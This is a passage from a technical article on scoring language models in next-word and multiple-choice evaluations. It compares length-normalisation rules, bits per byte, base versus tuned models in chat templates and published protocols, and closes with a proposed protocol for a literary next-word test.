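Every extra token can only lower this sum, so it tends to favour short answers. In the table, u is a neutral prompt with no question, such as "Answer:".

| Rule | Formula | Purpose |
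|---|---|---|
| Sum | $\ell(a)$ | Gives the log-probability of this exact wording |
| Per token | $\ell(a)/n$ | Reduces the advantage of short answers |
| Per byte or character | $\ell(a)/\text{bytes}(a)$ | Does the same without counting tokens |
| Rescaled over the options | $e^{\ell(a)}/\sum_k e^{\ell(a_k)}$ | Gives each answer's share among the allowed answers |
| Neutral prompt subtracted | $\ell(a)-\log P(a \mid u)$ | Corrects for wordings that are common or rare whatever the question |

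These rules can give different results. In the kitchen-drawer story, suppose " knife", with its leading space, is one token of 6 bytes with a log-probability of −1.6, while " kitchen knife" is two tokens totaling 14 bytes with a log-probability of −2.4. Suppose that after a neutral prompt their log-probabilities are −8 and −13.

| Rule | " knife" | " kitchen knife" | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
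| Sum | −1.6 | −2.4 | " knife" |
| Per token | −1.6 | −1.2 | " kitchen knife" |
| Per byte | −0.27 | −0.17 | " kitchen knife" |
| Rescaled over the two options | 69% | 31% | " knife" |
| Neutral prompt subtracted | 6.4 | 10.6 | " kitchen knife" |

This model would continue with "knife" about 20 percent of the time and with "kitchen knife" about 9 percent. The sum is therefore the right rule for a next-word test. Averages are more useful in multiple-choice tests, where the right answer may be longer than the wrong ones.

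Some evaluators average an answer's score over its characters rather than its tokens, because token counts depend on the tokenizer. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, a proposed standard for testing base models, argue that this dependence doesn't matter when one model chooses among several answers, since the tokenizer stays the same. They also note that averaging per character can favour "yes" over "no" only because "yes" has one more letter.

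### Bits per byte

The tokenizer does matter when evaluators compare losses between models. nanochat's *loss evaluation*, part of an open-source project for training small chat models, gives the usual solution:

$$\text{bits per byte}=\frac{\text{total loss in nats}}{\ln 2 \times \text{total bytes}}$$

Suppose two models score the same 400-byte passage. Model A splits it into 100 tokens with an average loss of 2.4 nats, and model B splits it into 80 tokens with an average loss of 2.8. Model A has the lower perplexity, 11.0 against 16.4. But model A's total loss is 240 nats and model B's is 224, so model B gave the passage a higher probability. Bits per byte ranks the models correctly, with 0.87 for model A and 0.81 for model B.

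A base model and its tuned version usually share a tokenizer, so loss per token is good enough for comparing them. Evaluators need bits per byte when they add a second family of models. The nanochat code also leaves out the loss on tokens that have no bytes, presumably special markers whose loss would otherwise be added to the total when a chat template is used.

Evaluators must also decide how to split long texts. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) warn that cutting a text into separate chunks favours models with longer context windows. Their lm-evaluation-harness scores each document separately, has the model predict every token exactly once, and gives the last chunk as much earlier text as fits in the context window.

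### Subtracting a neutral prompt

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) proposed the neutral-prompt rule because different wordings of the same idea compete for probability. One example asks what someone should use to submerge himself in water. The right option is "Whirlpool bath", but a model will give much more probability to "Bathtub", which isn't on the list. This leaves less for "Whirlpool bath", so a wrong but common option such as "Puddle" may score higher. The rule takes each option's log-probability after the question and subtracts its log-probability after a short neutral prompt, which measures how much the question raised it.

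The table shows the accuracy in percent of the largest GPT-3 model on four of their multiple-choice tests, without solved examples.

| Test | Sum | Per token | Neutral prompt subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| StoryCloze (endings of five-sentence stories) | 79.3 | 83.1 | 84.0 |
| HellaSwag (continuations of a passage) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

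Holtzman and colleagues think subtracting a continuation's own probability fails on HellaSwag because a language model wrote the wrong continuations, which stay on topic but are odd in themselves. The subtraction removes the evidence of that oddness. This is a serious drawback for a literary test, since predicting prose includes predicting what well-formed prose looks like.

Their evidence that competition between wordings causes the low scores is mixed. In one experiment, they swapped questions and answers in a test of cause and effect, so that the model always scored the same string and no wordings could compete. If competition were the main problem, the plain sum should have been more accurate after the swap. It improved for only four of eight model sizes, and the largest model's accuracy fell from 85.2 to 83.6 percent.

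A next-word test measures how much probability the model gave the word the author actually wrote. Subtracting that word's score under a neutral prompt would instead measure how much the context changed the score.

### Which rules remove a refusal's share

Suppose tuning moves a share ρ of the probability at the first token to a refusal and reduces every other token's probability in proportion. The log-probability of every possible answer then changes by ln(1 − ρ). In the first "knife" example, ρ was one half, so the loss was 0.693 nats.

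Rescaling over the options removes this loss completely, because the factor 1 − ρ appears in both the numerator and the denominator. This works only with plain sums. If the evaluator averages scores by length, the refusal's share no longer cancels, and Qian and colleagues note that the rescaled scores are no longer true probabilities. Rescaling also hides how often the model would have refused, so evaluators should report that separately.

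Subtracting an answer's score after a neutral prompt corrects for the probability lost to refusals only if the model is equally likely to refuse both prompts. That is doubtful when the original prompt describes a violent scene and the neutral prompt is just "Answer:", which contains nothing to refuse.

When every answer loses the same amount of log-probability, summed scores fall by the full amount and the ranking stays the same. Averaging divides the loss by the number of tokens or bytes, so shorter answers lose more and the ranking can change. For example, if " knife" starts with a total of −1.0 and " kitchen knife" with −2.5, " knife" ranks first per byte, at −0.167 against −0.179. After each total falls by 0.693 nats, " kitchen knife" ranks first, at −0.228 against −0.282. The per-token ranking reverses too.

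Like perplexity, bits per byte over a long passage dilutes the loss but doesn't remove it. If the model's word predictions have changed, none of these rules can undo that, and the score should reflect the change.

### Testing both models in both formats

Evaluators can separate the effect of tuning from the effect of the format by running a base model and its tuned version each in two ways, on raw text and in the chat template. The words to predict have to be the same in all four runs, so in the template runs the passage goes in the assistant's turn, as a reply already under way.

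The losses in this table are invented, in nats per token.

| | Raw text | Chat template | Effect of the template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.40 | 2.50 | +0.10 |
| Tuned model | 2.65 | 2.55 | −0.10 |
| Effect of tuning | +0.25 | +0.05 | |

Evaluators commonly compare the base model on raw text (2.40) with the tuned model in its template (2.55), which gives a gap of 0.15. The full table shows that tuning raised the loss on raw text by 0.25 and that the template recovered 0.10 of it. The size of tuning's effect therefore depends on the format. An evaluator who cares about plain documents should report 0.25, and one comparing each model in its best format should report 0.15.

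The design fails if the base model never learned the template's markers. Suppose its loss in the template is 3.60 instead of 2.50 for this reason. Tuning would then appear to lower the loss by 1.05 nats, although it may mainly have taught the model what the markers mean. The other three runs remain valid, so the evaluator can still report the effect of tuning on raw text and the effect of the template on the tuned model.

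A format that a model hasn't learned can hide a great deal of knowledge. Biderman and colleagues tested the base model GPT-NeoX-20B on easy science questions. It scored 72.4 percent when they compared the probabilities of the full answers, but 26.5 percent, about chance, when it had to choose a letter. Gu and colleagues found that one version of the OLMo base model did no better than chance on lettered questions until it had trained on about 400 billion tokens, although scoring the full answers showed some knowledge earlier.

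One remedy is to add a third format with plain labels such as "User:" and "Assistant:", which appear in the ordinary text a base model is trained on. The evaluator can also check the base model's loss at each position in the passage. If the loss is high only for the first few tokens after the markers, excluding those tokens for both models may be enough. If it stays high throughout, the run is unusable.

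Software can cause a similar failure. If a base model's tokenizer has no template, lm-evaluation-harness either applies none or uses a generic one and warns that this is "very error-prone". The evaluator should supply the tuned model's template explicitly. Recent base models may have the opposite problem, because their pretraining data can include instruction material.

### When base scores fail to predict tuned scores

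Developers often test base models to decide which one to tune. *BOSE* (Luan, Tian and colleagues, 2025) checked whether the better-scoring base model also becomes the better tuned model. It ranked six Llama base models, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, on six tests of mathematics and logic, then compared each ranking with that of the tuned versions. The models wrote out their answers.

With the instruction prompt normally used for tuned models, the rankings agreed only moderately, with an average Kendall's τ of 0.41 (1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order). When Luan and colleagues then gave the base models solved examples under the labels "Problem:" and "Solution:", and stopped the output whenever a model began a new problem, the average rose to 0.78.

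The instruction prompt had hidden large differences between the base models. With that prompt, Llama 3.1 70B scored 17.7 percent on a Chinese primary-school mathematics test and Llama 3.1 8B scored 20.6 percent. With the new prompt, they scored 76.1 and 53.4 percent.

Better prompts helped much less when the models were similar. Luan and colleagues took 16 checkpoints from their own training runs and tuned each in the same way. The average τ was 0.07 with the instruction prompt and 0.26 with the new one. A τ of 0.26 means base scores put about 63 percent of pairs in the right order, compared with 50 percent by chance. Some of the disagreement is probably noise, because checkpoints of similar strength are hard to rank on any test.

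The study ran base models with both prompts but tuned models with only the instruction prompt, so it can't show how much solved examples would have helped the tuned models. It also didn't test loss on fiction, which may predict a tuned model's results better or worse than mathematics scores do.

### What published protocols have in common

Evaluators need a shared protocol because published scores for the same model can differ widely. Gu and colleagues found scores from 48.8 to 67.6 percent for Llama 2 13B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The model trailed Llama 3 8B by less than a point on Hugging Face's leaderboard, but by 11 points in Meta's own figures, which came from questions with lettered answer options.

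OLMES specifies the prompts, the five solved examples and the length adjustment for each of ten multiple-choice tests. Evaluators run every model with both lettered and full-text answers and count the higher score. This is fair to weak models that can't yet answer by letter, but taking the higher of two scores can also reward luck. Qian and colleagues found that the best score across several prompts was 3 points above the average even at their earliest checkpoints, when the models had barely been trained.

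For lm-evaluation-harness, Biderman and colleagues follow the procedure that most model developers agree on, if there is one. Otherwise they use a clear official version of the test or, if none exists, the common practice among evaluators. They argue that developers are hard to influence and often keep their models private, so others have to copy the developers' methods to get comparable scores. The drawback is that developers help set the rules for judging their own models.

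The table compares these two with more recent practice at Fraunhofer IIS (Hangya and colleagues, 2025), Ant Group (Luan and colleagues, 2025) and the University of Oslo (Qian and colleagues, 2026).

| Protocol | Models | What the evaluator scores | Length adjustment | Solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMES | Base | Letters and full answers, whichever is higher | Set for each test | 5 |
| lm-evaluation-harness | Any | Set for each test | Usually reports the sum and per character | Set for each test |
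| Hangya and colleagues | Base | Full answers | By length | None on most tests, 5 for school mathematics |
| Luan and colleagues | Base and tuned | Written answers, or full answers for multiple choice | Perplexity for multiple choice | Yes, for written answers from base models |
| Qian and colleagues | Base | Full answers for small models | Per character | 5 |

Researchers broadly agree that small base models do better when evaluators score full answers instead of answer letters, and that solved examples usually help base models. Biderman et al. and Gu et al. also insist that evaluators publish their exact prompts and code.

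*Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) uses OLMES's length adjustments for eight tests and the plain sum for BLiMP, a grammar test that OLMES doesn't cover. But citing OLMES isn't enough to make scores comparable. Hangya and colleagues follow it in scoring full answers but give no solved examples on most tests.

Evaluators disagree even about how to average scores. MMLU has 57 subjects of different sizes. Gu and colleagues weight each subject equally and report that this rarely makes a big difference. Biderman and colleagues think it is correct to weight each question equally, and put the difference at several percentage points.

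Such choices can determine which model looks best. Qian and colleagues scored six Norwegian models under two plausible setups. One used full answers, plain sums and accuracy, and the other used letters, per-character averages and the probability of the right answer. The second ranking was largely the reverse of the first (τ = −0.6), and only 3 of the 15 pairs of models kept the same order.

No common standard exists for comparing base and tuned models across chat formats. OLMES leaves chat messages and answer extraction to future work. Evaluators also disagree on how to count blocked items, as the different scores for Claude Fable 5 showed. Biderman and colleagues call for shared reporting standards across the field.

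### A protocol for a literary next-word test

The following procedure combines the parts of these protocols that suit fiction with the controls that tuned models and chat services require.

1. Collect the passages. Use about 200 unpublished stories, with the authors' permission, to limit the risk that models have memorised them. Take five passages from each and cut every passage at a random word, so that the evaluator's sense of what is guessable doesn't shape the test. Record the genre and mark violent or sexual scenes. With 1,000 independent passages, an accuracy of 60 percent has a 95 percent margin of about 3 points. Passages from one story resemble each other, so the real margin is wider, and the evaluator should calculate it by resampling whole stories.

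2. Score the downloadable models by probability. Add up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in the author's next word, without averaging them, and report the mean loss per word. Also score the author's next 50 words in bits per byte, which makes the result depend less on how a model tends to begin a reply.

3. Run each base model and its tuned version on raw text and in the tuned model's template, with the passage in the assistant's turn and the same short request before it. Add a run with plain "User:" and "Assistant:" labels in case the base model doesn't know the markers.

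4. Test chat services by their written answers. Put one passage in each conversation and ask for the next word only. If the service doesn't allow a temperature of zero, repeat each request ten times. Fix the matching rule in advance and report the share of replies that give the author's word. Run the downloadable tuned models through the same procedure. If they rank in the same order by written answers as by loss, a service's place in the written test is some evidence of where it would rank by loss. The two kinds of score still belong in separate tables.

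5. Fix the settings before the first run, and publish them:
   - the model and tokenizer versions, and the date of each run
   - the system prompt, the start token and the space before the answer
   - the amount of earlier text the model receives, and the numerical precision
   - the temperature, the reasoning setting and the limit on reply length
   - the number of retries, and whether a fallback is on

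6. Log every passage that gets no answer. Record whether the model wrote a refusal or a filter blocked the exchange, the stop reason and policy area, any text that came before the block, and which model finally answered. Downloadable models can score every passage, so their loss on the blocked ones shows whether those are harder to predict than the rest.

7. Publish the results of all the format runs for each pair of models, with the differences between them and their margins of error. For services, give the refusal and block rates by type of scene next to the strict, blended and answered-only scores. Biderman and colleagues distinguish the variation from choosing different questions from the variation between repeated runs, and results for services need both. Release the code, the prompts and the score for each passage, but only a small sample of the stories, because developers could train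 later models on the rest.
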